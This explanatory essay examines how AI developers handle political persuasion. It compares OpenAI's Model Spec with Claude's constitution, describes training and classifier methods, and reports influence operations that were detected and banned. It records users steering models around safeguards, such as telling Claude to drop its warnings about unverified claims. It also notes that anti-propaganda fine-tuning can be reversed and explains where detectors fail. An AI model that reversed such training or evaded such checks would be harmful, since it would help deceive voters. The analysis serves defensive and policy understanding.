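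The constitution says Claude should not tell even the small social lies that most people consider harmless. This standard of honesty applies only to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice, so it does not rule out an essay that argues for a position Claude would not endorse. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, one side of a debate or a character's speech, both parties understand that the text does not state Claude's views, so writing it is not lying.

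This distinction only determines whether Claude has been honest with the user. The essay may still deceive its readers, who were not part of the conversation and may not know who wrote it or why. Under the constitution, Claude weighs that likely harm to other people against the value of helping. Claude can therefore refuse to write a fake letter from a voter on grounds of harm rather than its own honesty.

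The same division applies to manipulation. The constitution bars Claude from influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their judgement, which is close to the "bypassing reason" test in some definitions of propaganda. But this rule covers only how Claude treats the people it deals with. If a user wants a frightening leaflet for others to read, Claude has to judge how much harm the leaflet could do.

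On politics, the constitution compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. If asked for its view, it may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. The constitution warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic summarises the aim as treating political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

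ChatGPT and Claude would probably handle the candidate's email to tenants differently under these two documents. OpenAI's rule about audiences means ChatGPT should avoid tailoring the email to tenants. Claude could write the tailored email if it is accurate, since telling tenants about a rent plan does them no obvious harm. OpenAI's approach is easier to predict and test. Anthropic's allows more honest targeting, but users have to rely on the model to distinguish relevant arguments from exploitative ones.

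### The same essay for two purposes

Suppose a student asks for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter immigration limits, to read out in a debate class. Another user asks for the same essay and adds that it will go on a local news site under ten invented names.

Under either specification, the model should write the student's essay. The Spec allows it because the essay addresses a general audience. The constitution allows it because Claude would not be sincerely asserting the argument, and a speech in a classroom is unlikely to hurt anyone.

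The second request differs only in the purpose the user states. The Spec's rule on political manipulation doesn't clearly apply, because the essay still addresses no particular group. A rule on illicit behaviour fits better, since it requires a model to refuse help it would give in another context if the user reveals an illicit intention. In OpenAI's example, the model should give the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius to someone who merely asks for it, but not to someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy. The Spec doesn't say whether posting under invented names is "illicit". OpenAI's usage policy forbids it, but the Spec also says that policy violations that depend on how people use a text are hard to deal with through the model's behaviour. The model will probably refuse, but that depends on how it interprets "illicit".

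Claude has a more direct reason to refuse because the user has said they plan to deceive readers about how many people hold a view. Such deception harms third parties, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits it.

| Request | Cue under the Model Spec | Cue under Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for a debate class | General audience, so write it | Writing on request, with little risk of harm, so write it |
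| Essay to post under ten invented names | Stated intention, so probably refuse | Stated plan to deceive readers, so refuse |
| Essay with no purpose given | Assume good intentions and write it | Most people who ask have ordinary reasons, so write it |
| Essay adapted to persuade retired Catholic women | A named group, so refuse the tailoring | Depends on whether it exploits them |

The third request in the table shows the weakness of relying on a stated purpose, since the second user could get the essay by deleting the sentence that gives the purpose. The model isn't supposed to guard against this by questioning users, because OpenAI's Spec says it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would annoy honest users without stopping dishonest ones, who would lie.

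For requests like this, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Of a thousand people who ask for an essay on immigration, most will be students, campaigners or curious readers, and the few who run fake accounts gain only a text they could have written themselves. The balance changes if the message asks for ten versions, each in the voice of a different resident with an invented job and street. Novelists and researchers who test detection software might also want that, but they would make up a smaller share of the thousand than the students, campaigners and curious readers did. The task itself is then evidence of possible misuse, and the user cannot remove that evidence without giving up part of what they want.

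### From a written rule to a trained model

Training starts with a written rule and a few clear examples. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. Many rules come with short, borderline sample requests, each with an answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

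The developer then needs many more requests, including both ones the model should refuse and ones it should help with. The debate-class essay and the fake-names essay make a useful pair because their subject is the same. If every example that the model should refuse mentioned immigration and no acceptable example did, the model could learn to refuse the subject. Anthropic uses a similar balance when it tests Claude on elections, with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, some of which ask for campaign content.

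Next, the developer needs good answers for the model to learn from. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it planned to give the spec to the researchers and trainers who do this work, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly.

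OpenAI researchers described a way of doing this, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It has two stages:

- The researchers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant part of the written policy. The model works through how the policy applies and then answers. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the best ones. They then remove the policy from the request and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rule without having it in view.
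- In the second stage, the model practises on further requests, and a grader with access to the policy rewards good answers. The grader does not see the model's reasoning at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write whatever pleases the grader.

In a good training example for the essay with ten invented names, the model would reason that the false authorship is the problem, then refuse and offer to write an essay under the user's own name. For the debate class, it would reason that no rule prohibits the request and then write the essay.

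OpenAI published another method, rule-based rewards, earlier in 2024. Researchers break a good answer down into simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer lectures the user". A grading model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the training system adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

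Here each p is the estimated probability that a statement is true, and each w is its weight for that type of request. Suppose the helpfulness score is 2 for a full essay and 0.5 for a polite refusal. For the request with invented names, the rules might subtract 3 from an answer that complies and add 1 to a refusal without a lecture, so the refusal would score 1.5 and the essay −1. For the debate class, the rules would instead add 1 to the essay and subtract 3 from the refusal, so the essay would score 3 and the refusal −2.5. The weights let a developer penalise over-refusal (refusing requests that the rules allow) as directly as harmful help.

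The researchers demonstrated these two methods on subjects such as self-harm, criminal advice and extremism, not on campaign writing. Graders may find political persuasion harder to judge, because they would have to decide whether an appeal to tenants is relevant or exploitative, and people disagree about that too.

Anthropic's published methods also use a model to judge its own work. In constitutional AI, which its researchers introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons supply the reward for further training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the current constitution to produce example conversations and rank possible replies.

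Character training applies this approach to traits. In the version Anthropic described in 2024, Claude writes messages that are relevant to a trait, drafts several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic uses character training to make Claude even-handed, meaning that it treats opposing political viewpoints equally well.

A model may keep acting on a trait it learned in training after the developer's policy changes. In a November 2025 post on political bias, Anthropic listed some traits it had used in training Claude, including one against writing rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as political advertising or propaganda. Read strictly, that trait would stop Claude from writing even an honest campaign advertisement, which Anthropic's usage policy now allows. By April 2026 Anthropic was counting campaign content as legitimate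 in its tests, so it does not seem to want the strict reading.

Finally, developers add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, every conversation starts with explicit instructions on political neutrality. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own prompts, so their users may get only the tendency the model learned in training. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT or its other consumer products. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, so system prompts are useful when a new problem appears during an election.

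Even so, models do not fully follow the specifications. OpenAI says that training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and that no set of examples covers every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail on an unfamiliar request. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than on OpenAI's Spec as a whole.

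### Training a model out of propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, tested whether training can reduce propaganda. They first told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was a factual assistant and should not produce propagandistic material, and then asked it for propaganda. Their detection software still classed 99 per cent of its articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. This suggests that businesses may not be able to rely on a one-line instruction alone, although a longer prompt might have done better, and companies normally use prompts to reinforce behaviour they have already trained.

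The researchers then retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small version of Meta's downloadable model. They took 1,000 news articles, about half of which they classed as propaganda, and had Llama write the opposite version of each. This gave them a propagandistic article and a neutral one on the same thesis, and they used the neutral one as the model answer. They compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles.
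- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both articles and makes the neutral one more likely relative to the propaganda, without a separate reward model.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation of the neutral article with a penalty based on the odds of producing each version.

They asked each version of the model to write propaganda on 250 new theses, then used software to count the uses of five techniques: name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation.

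| Training | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

ORPO worked best on both measures, cutting the number of techniques by more than 90%. DPO left twice as many articles classed as propaganda as SFT did, although its articles contained slightly fewer techniques. The software that classified the articles had also helped to sort the training articles, which could have made the results look better than they were. As a check, two annotators who did not know the software's classifications read 50 of the ORPO articles. One classed 49 as free of propaganda, and the other classed all 50 that way.

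Jose and colleagues did not measure whether the training made the model worse at ordinary persuasive writing, and there is reason to expect that it did. Every preferred example was a neutral news article rather than an honest speech or a signed opinion piece. A model trained this way might respond to the debate student with a balanced report on immigration, which would be useless in a debate. To test this, the researchers would need to ask the retrained model for legitimate advocacy and have readers judge whether it still makes a good case.

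The method also differs from refusal training because it teaches the model to write a neutral article instead of the one the user requested. If the model does this without comment, the user may not realise that it has declined part of the task. OpenAI's examples are better in this respect, because the user learns what the model won't write before it offers an alternative.

Anyone running a downloadable model like Llama can remove this protection. Someone with the same pairs of articles could swap the preferred and rejected versions and use ORPO to train the model to write more propaganda.

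## Can a classifier recognise propaganda from the text?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement the model's training with a classifier, a second model that sorts each conversation into categories. A classifier usually gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. Academic researchers have built classifiers to detect propaganda techniques in news articles, including those that Jose and colleagues used to score their retrained models. AI companies have separately built classifiers to moderate conversations, and the best-known public ones have no category for propaganda.

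### Teaching software to spot techniques

Early propaganda detectors judged whole articles. Their training data labelled every article from a news site as propaganda if a media-rating website classed the site as propagandistic. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, objected that such sites also run ordinary news to gain credibility, while respected ones sometimes push an agenda. They instead had people mark the exact words that use a propaganda technique. Their collection covers 451 articles and 18 techniques, which expand on the seven devices that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis listed in the 1930s.

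They left out card stacking because nobody can spot an omission without consulting other sources. The Bayer advertisement, which misled buyers through what it didn't mention, could therefore go unlabelled. The techniques they kept have short definitions that a reader can apply to the words alone. For example, loaded language means words with strong emotional implications, and an appeal to fear seeks support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative.

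In early trials, ordinary readers were unlikely to recognise even blatant propaganda if they agreed with it, so the researchers hired professional annotators. Two of them read each article separately and then settled their differences with a third person, which took 395 hours in all. The two pairs of annotators scored only 0.30 and 0.34 for agreement on which words to mark, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

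The annotators seldom gave the same words different labels. More often, one marked a passage that the other missed. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had noticed. The finished collection has 7,485 marked passages, most of which a trained annotator had missed at first. Loaded language and name-calling make up just over half of the total. Only 15 passages are straw men, which is very few for a classifier to learn from.

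### How well the software does

Researchers usually report results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked passages that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's passages that the software marked.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an article contains 20 loaded phrases and the software marks 25 phrases, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Software that marked every phrase in the article would have perfect recall but a poor F1, because its precision would be low.

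SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams test their software on the same language data. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, describe one that used an enlarged version of the 2019 collection, with the rarest techniques merged or dropped to leave 14 labels. The best system for finding propaganda passages scored 51.55 out of 100, with a precision of 57 and a recall of 47, even though the scoring gave partial credit for overlaps. (The organisers later found a bug in the scoring software, but it made no significant difference to the ranking.)

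Teams could increase recall by accepting lower precision, or the reverse. One team marked so much text that it found 80% of the propaganda, but its precision was only 17%. Another reached 67% precision but found only 28% of the propaganda.

In a separate test, the organisers supplied the passages and asked only which technique each one used. The best system scored 62.07 overall, with 77 on loaded language but only 8 on the label that combined bandwagon appeals with attempts to discredit an idea by linking it to hated people.

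For the more ambitious SemEval-2023 Task 3, about 40 annotators used 60 pages of guidelines to mark 23 techniques in some 1,600 articles in six languages. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) reports an agreement of 0.34 before discussion, on a measure where the recommended minimum is 0.67. The two curators, who were more experienced and helped settle disputes, reached 0.59. When annotators had marked nearly the same words, they disagreed about the label "loaded language" only 4% of the time, compared with 44% for repetition and 50% for red herrings.

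Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, rather than to differences in taste. Some media analysts used their own knowledge of a subject, which the guidelines prohibited, or treated the task as fact-checking. The prohibition makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that a label doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

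The competition's organisers scored the software on whole paragraphs and added three languages for which teams had no training data. The best F1 score for identifying techniques was about 38 in English and 55 in Italian. These scores partly reflect the difficulty of the labels. If trained people agree this loosely, software that labels text as well as one of them will still have some of its labels counted as wrong.

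### What large language models changed

Jose and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 in which large language models did much worse at finding propaganda techniques than smaller models trained on labelled examples. In one of these, Jose and Greenstadt found that GPT-4 scored 0.16, against 0.67 for a trained version of RoBERTa, a model from 2019 that is small by today's standards. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but the test rewards marking the same words as the annotators, and even a model that understands the article perfectly may mark different ones.

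Researchers are now comparing ways to close that gap. *ProBel* (2026), which covers Arabic and English, compares three groups of models: those given only instructions and definitions, those also shown similar solved examples, and those trained on the task. A company would prefer definitions to be enough, since it could then change a rule without paying people to label new examples. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) compares masked models such as RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words, with causal models such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word.

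The detectors that Jose and colleagues built in 2026, all versions of RoBERTa, have much better reported results. The one for whole articles reached an F1 of 0.98. Six others, each trained on one technique, averaged 0.82 when they had to detect whether a sentence contained the technique, but only 0.30 when they had to find the exact phrase. To reduce false alarms, the researchers counted a technique only if its detector gave a score of at least 0.90. They also dropped the technique "doubt" from their results because its detector agreed too little with human readers.

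In their error analysis, one of the remaining detectors mistook a report that sugar prices were "languishing" for loaded language, and another mistook a message about praying for "our state" after an earthquake for flag-waving. A journalist who quotes an insult can trigger the name-calling detector.

The article detector also flagged 14.4% of the articles that Llama 3.1 wrote when asked for something other than propaganda, and 24.5% of Mistral Small 3's, but none of GPT-4o's. Some of these flags may have been correct, because a model does not always write neutrally when instructed to.

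The detector that scored 0.98 learned to separate propaganda from other news articles, mostly using examples from sites that a rating website had already sorted into propagandistic and reliable. A 2023 system mentioned in *Unmasking Propaganda* scored similarly, 97.76 out of 100, on a large dataset sorted in the same way. Neither result shows whether software can tell propaganda from an honest campaign speech, a distinction that anyone applying a usage policy has to make.

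### A celebrated speech under the labels

When the organisers of SemEval-2020 needed an example of repetition, they chose Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech of 1963. Anyone who continues through the same part of the speech with their definitions will find several more techniques:

- Repetition: King returns again and again to the word "dream".
- Flag-waving: he roots his dream in "the American dream" and calls on the nation to live up to its creed.
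- Appeal to authority: he quotes the Declaration of Independence on equality and offers no further evidence.
- Loaded language: he describes Mississippi as "sweltering with the heat of oppression".
- Exaggeration: he imagines the same state as "an oasis of freedom and justice".

A detector that found all five would be working correctly. Some definitions of propaganda would include King's speech, and Bernays would have seen nothing wrong with that. But King spoke under his own name to a crowd that knew what he wanted, and no company's policy on deception would forbid a model from helping to write the speech.

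A public relations firm could invent a resident and post this true statement under the resident's name: "The tram would cut the journey from Elm Street to the hospital from forty minutes to fifteen." None of the 14 labels applies to the statement, so a technique detector would not flag the post, although Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit it.

The labels can still be useful. Da San Martino and colleagues wanted software that could show readers why it had flagged an article and teach them to spot the techniques themselves, much as the Institute for Propaganda Analysis had hoped to do in classrooms. Counting the techniques can also indicate something about an article's style, since Jose and colleagues found significantly more of them in propaganda than in other articles, although a good speech would probably contain many of them too.

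### What moderation classifiers look for

AI companies base their moderation classifiers on lists of harms, which researchers call taxonomies. The table compares several of them. Developers use the last two mainly to test models, but can also train classifiers on them.

| Taxonomy | Elections | Disinformation in general | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | No | No | No |
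| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (Meta, 2024 and 2025) | False information about voting | No | No |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint (2024 version) | No | No | No |
| MLCommons hazard list (AILuminate 1.0, 2024) | Only as a kind of specialised advice | No | No |
| AIR 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Llama Guard is a language model that labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the category of any violation. The first version had six categories, such as violence and criminal planning. Llama Guard 3 has 14, including one called "Elections", which covers only factual errors about how elections work, including when, where and how to vote. That includes the false closing time for a polling station but not a false claim about a candidate's tax plan.

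Even a polling place's closing time is hard for such a model to judge. "The polls close at six" is harmless where it is true, but a classifier that cannot look up local voting hours has to guess whether it is. Meta warns in its documentation that the elections category may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where errors in this category matter a great deal.

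OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service. The version it released in September 2024 scores text in 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A leaflet that calls for an attack on a polling station would score highly for violence, but one that gives the wrong date for the election would probably score low in every category.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, lists 12 hazards. It mentions elections alongside finance, health and law as fields in which a model can give harmful advice. This covers a chatbot that misinforms its user, but not a user who wants help misinforming others.

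AIR 2024 is much broader because it starts from existing rules, sorting everything that eight government policies and 16 company policies restricted into 314 categories. These cover topics such as political persuasion, influencing politics, deterring people from voting, and misinformation and disinformation. However, the list still includes rules that companies have since changed, such as Anthropic's 2024 ban on promoting candidates. A developer who trained a classifier on AIR's category of political persuasion and used it to enforce Anthropic's current policy could wrongly flag honest campaign speeches.

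The gaps in the narrower lists are partly deliberate, because most requests for political persuasion are legitimate and a ready-made "propaganda" score would tempt developers to block them. A request for bomb-making instructions, by contrast, is usually dangerous whoever sends it, so a classifier can tell a lot from the wording.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples which texts break a company's rule. If the company changes the rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the model.

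Some newer classifiers take the rule as input each time they run. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for download in October 2025. A developer supplies a written policy and the text to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the text, then gives its decision. The developer can read the reasoning and can change the rule by editing the policy.

The next table applies four short policies to four texts. The entries show what a model should answer if it follows each policy correctly and sees only the text.

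| Policy: flag any text that... | Accurate campaign email to tenants | King's speech | Elm Street comment | "The polls close at six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is designed to influence people | Flag | Flag | Flag | Depends on intent |
| adapts a campaign message to a group | Flag | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| gives false information about voting | Clear | Clear | Clear | Flag if the polls close at another time |
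| hides its real author | Cannot tell | Clear | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The broad policy in the first row is close to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's definition and flags nearly everything. The second resembles one of OpenAI's campaigning rules, and the third resembles Meta's elections category. The texts and the model are the same in every row, so scholars' disagreements about what propaganda is show up as differences in the output.

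A written policy makes this choice visible, and outsiders could criticise it if companies published the versions they use. Applying a policy still requires judgement. The annotators in 2023 disagreed even with 60 pages of guidelines, and a model given only a one-line ban on misleading information has even less guidance.

These models also make mistakes and take more computing power to run. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels on all of them. The larger version was correct less than half the time, though slightly more often than GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Its own systems use small, fast classifiers to decide which content a slower reasoning model should check.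 Even so, this reasoning has used as much as 16% of the computing power behind some of its launches.

### Why a classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong almost every time

Violations of election rules are so rare that even a very good classifier would produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million.

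Suppose that a classifier is right 99% of the time, both about violations and about innocent conversations. In a million conversations it would catch about 20 violations, missing one only occasionally. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,980, or about 10,000. Only about one flag in 500 would be correct. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

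The base rate is the share of conversations that break the rules. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 50,000 conversations that follow the rules.

The estimate of 0.002% is uncertain. If it refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 47 in a million because of sampling error alone. At the top of that range, roughly one flag in 200 would be correct. The estimate also leaves out any violation that Anthropic failed to recognise, such as a request that looked innocent because the user hid its purpose.

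Anthropic's estimate shows that much better methods exist. If Anthropic had used a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations and had not checked the results, it would have reported a violation rate of about 1%, roughly 500 times its actual estimate.

Narrowing the search can improve precision. In the same analysis, Anthropic found that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics in a broad sense. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that those shares rose to more than 5% and about 10% on Election Day. The table assumes 20 violations per million conversations, a perfect filter for the topic, and no violations outside that topic.

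| Conversations checked, per million | Number | Violations caught | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Political, in an ordinary week | 57,500 | 20 | 575 | 3% |
| About elections, in an ordinary week | 5,100 | 20 | 51 | 28% |
| About elections, on Election Day | 50,000 | 20 | 500 | 4% |

Filtering by topic helps a great deal in an ordinary week. Unless violations also increase, it helps less on Election Day, when people ask more honest questions about voting and reviewers have the least time. The filter could also discard the Elm Street comment because it mentions neither an election nor a party.

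Another option is to raise the threshold. If the classifier acts only on scores above 0.95 instead of 0.50, it wrongly flags fewer posts but misses more violations, much like the SemEval team's system that had a precision of 67% but found only 28% of the passages. The right threshold depends on what the company does with a flag. It can accept many false alarms if a flag only adds a link to official voting information, but it should accept very few if a flag suspends someone's account.

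Companies can also send flagged conversations to a slower check. Suppose a second classifier, also right 99% of the time, reviews all the flags from the million conversations. If its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, it would cut the 10,000 false flags to about 100 and keep nearly all the real violations. About one in six of the remaining 120 flags would then be correct. Checking these by hand at two minutes each would take about four hours, compared with more than 300 hours for the original 10,000.

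In practice, the two classifiers' mistakes will overlap. Both may wrongly flag a furious but honest speech about immigration for the same reason, particularly if engineers trained them on similar examples. The second check works best if it uses information that the first one lacked. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for signs of a violation and a threat intelligence team to investigate coordinated abuse.

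A classifier cannot detect hidden authorship from the message alone. If a real resident and an invented one post the same sentence about the tram, a classifier that reads only that sentence has to give both the same score, however capable it is. Other evidence could reveal the invented resident, such as one customer's request for 200 such comments in 200 different voices. Since the customer can spread those requests over many chats, the company has to compare conversations and examine the accounts behind them.

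## How do companies find influence operations on their own services?

Anthropic traced about 70 news sites to a single customer by comparing accounts and websites. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom, with its own X account and its own invented journalists. Together the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic attributes the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and described it in the September 2026 threat report that prompted its new policy section on deceptive campaigns.

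A reviewer who read one of these articles would have learned little, because many were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. Investigators relied on what the sites had in common. Their domains were registered from France within ten weeks of each other in mid-2025, and they all used the same hosting set-up. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

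### What investigators look at

A social media company usually finds an operation after its posts have begun to circulate. An AI developer may see it earlier, while its operators are still planning the campaign and choosing targets. But the developer can't see where the material goes after it leaves the model, and has to search the public web or ask other companies to find out.

Users often provide the most direct evidence, because they tell a chatbot things they would never publish. According to Anthropic, the person behind a Bangladeshi operation wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Statements like this establish intent, which a finished article rarely reveals. They are less reliable as evidence of results, because staff who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

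Investigators also look for a model's output online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. The user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI therefore thinks the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

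Companies also get leads from each other and from outside researchers. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to an account whose articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly an academic with a doctorate from Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a user who produced batches of 50 tweets praising Kenya's energy minister, written as if by ordinary citizens, and used the same template to promote shops. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who wrote pro-Russian material for a local radio station.

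### Which rules did the operations break?

Anthropic does not say which clause each influence operation broke, although it cites its ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour in a surveillance case in the same report. The rules in its current policy that best fit the LKM network are those against fake outlets and against hiding a common source. Anthropic could apply both without knowing who had paid. The network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported the country's government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network and could not confirm who the clients were.

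A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia involved much less writing. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it and advertised a "real-time political operations ecosystem" in its own documentation. Claude helped build the software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, a news site called Malaysia Pulse, and a system for profiling voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

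The fake accounts and the sale of tools for running them broke Anthropic's rules on deceptive activity. Nobody could have recognised most of this from the text, because software contains no political message. The dossiers were easier to spot. Claude found nothing in its own research to support the allegations, identified one document as material for political defamation, and refused some of the requests.

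The voter profiles are a less obvious breach because Anthropic has since dropped the voter-targeting rule that probably covered them at the time.

Anthropic linked three accounts in Iran to three state propaganda institutions, including a body under the culture ministry and a regional Islamic Propaganda Office. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the accounts' location was itself a problem. The users also prepared posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens, and attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

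A reviewer could have recognized the Iranian operations from some of their texts but not from others. Planning documents carried official branding and referred openly to a state doctrine of propaganda, but a finished post under a foreign writer's name would have revealed neither. Some of the work, such as planning the Supreme Leader's funeral, was ordinary administration and involved no deception.

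The Bangladeshi operation is the simplest to judge. One person in Gaibandha district used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. The operator said the material was for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work.

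Inventing news to mislead voters breaks Anthropic's rule on misleading information under almost any reading. But only someone who checked the facts would have found a single story suspicious. The operator made it clear that the stories were false by describing the output as "fake news".

### When the customers write for state media

The rule that four users broke by writing for Russian state media is much harder to identify, because much of what they did is normal newsroom work. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles for Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor turned material from Telegram channels into Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American audience. An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines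 from newswires and government sources. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a sub-editor.

Part of the breach involved false content. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former editor amplified fabricated and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu. Anthropic also describes a user in a Russian state media operation who told Claude to drop its warnings that some claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed. Both acts conflict with a rule against misleading information, but accurately translating a Moldovan poll does not.

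Concealment explains more of it. According to Anthropic, the users passed claims through a chain of outlets to make the claims seem independently confirmed. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent and presented the Kremlin's views as local commentary. Jowett and O'Donnell would probably call that grey or black propaganda. A state broadcaster that airs captions under its own name conceals much less. The users tried to conceal their identities, but a false name on a Claude account does not mislead television viewers.

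The sponsor alone should not be enough for a ban, because Anthropic has no published rule against working for a state broadcaster. Anthropic describes the outlets as sanctioned, and sanctions can make it illegal to serve a customer, but it does not give this as its reason for the bans. It also does not cite location as a reason, or say where the four users were.

Anthropic's definition of an influence operation includes attempts to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, typically but not necessarily while hiding who is responsible. The published evidence best supports treating concealment as the main breach and the claims about Sandu as another. For the broadcast captions, the evidence shows little beyond who employed the user. Anthropic may have had more evidence that it did not publish, but if not, it is applying a rule about sponsors that its policy does not contain.

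Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published material. One Sputnik Africa post was identical to Claude's text, and at least some of the material prepared for broadcast went on air. A filter could hardly have picked out the translated poll stories by their wording, because any news agency might have run them.

### A refused plan and a front organisation

ChatGPT refused to help with one Chinese operation, but that does not seem to have stopped it. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan called for fake accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents, so the text alone was enough to show that it broke OpenAI's ban on deceit.

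At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several sites, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed links to the far right. Hardly anyone had seen them, and the campaign's most popular video on one YouTube channel had four views.

The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, and investigators got most of their evidence from the user's later requests. Those requests also revealed a much larger effort to silence Chinese dissidents. The user said this effort employed 300 people in one province. According to one update, there were more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (0.3 per cent) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

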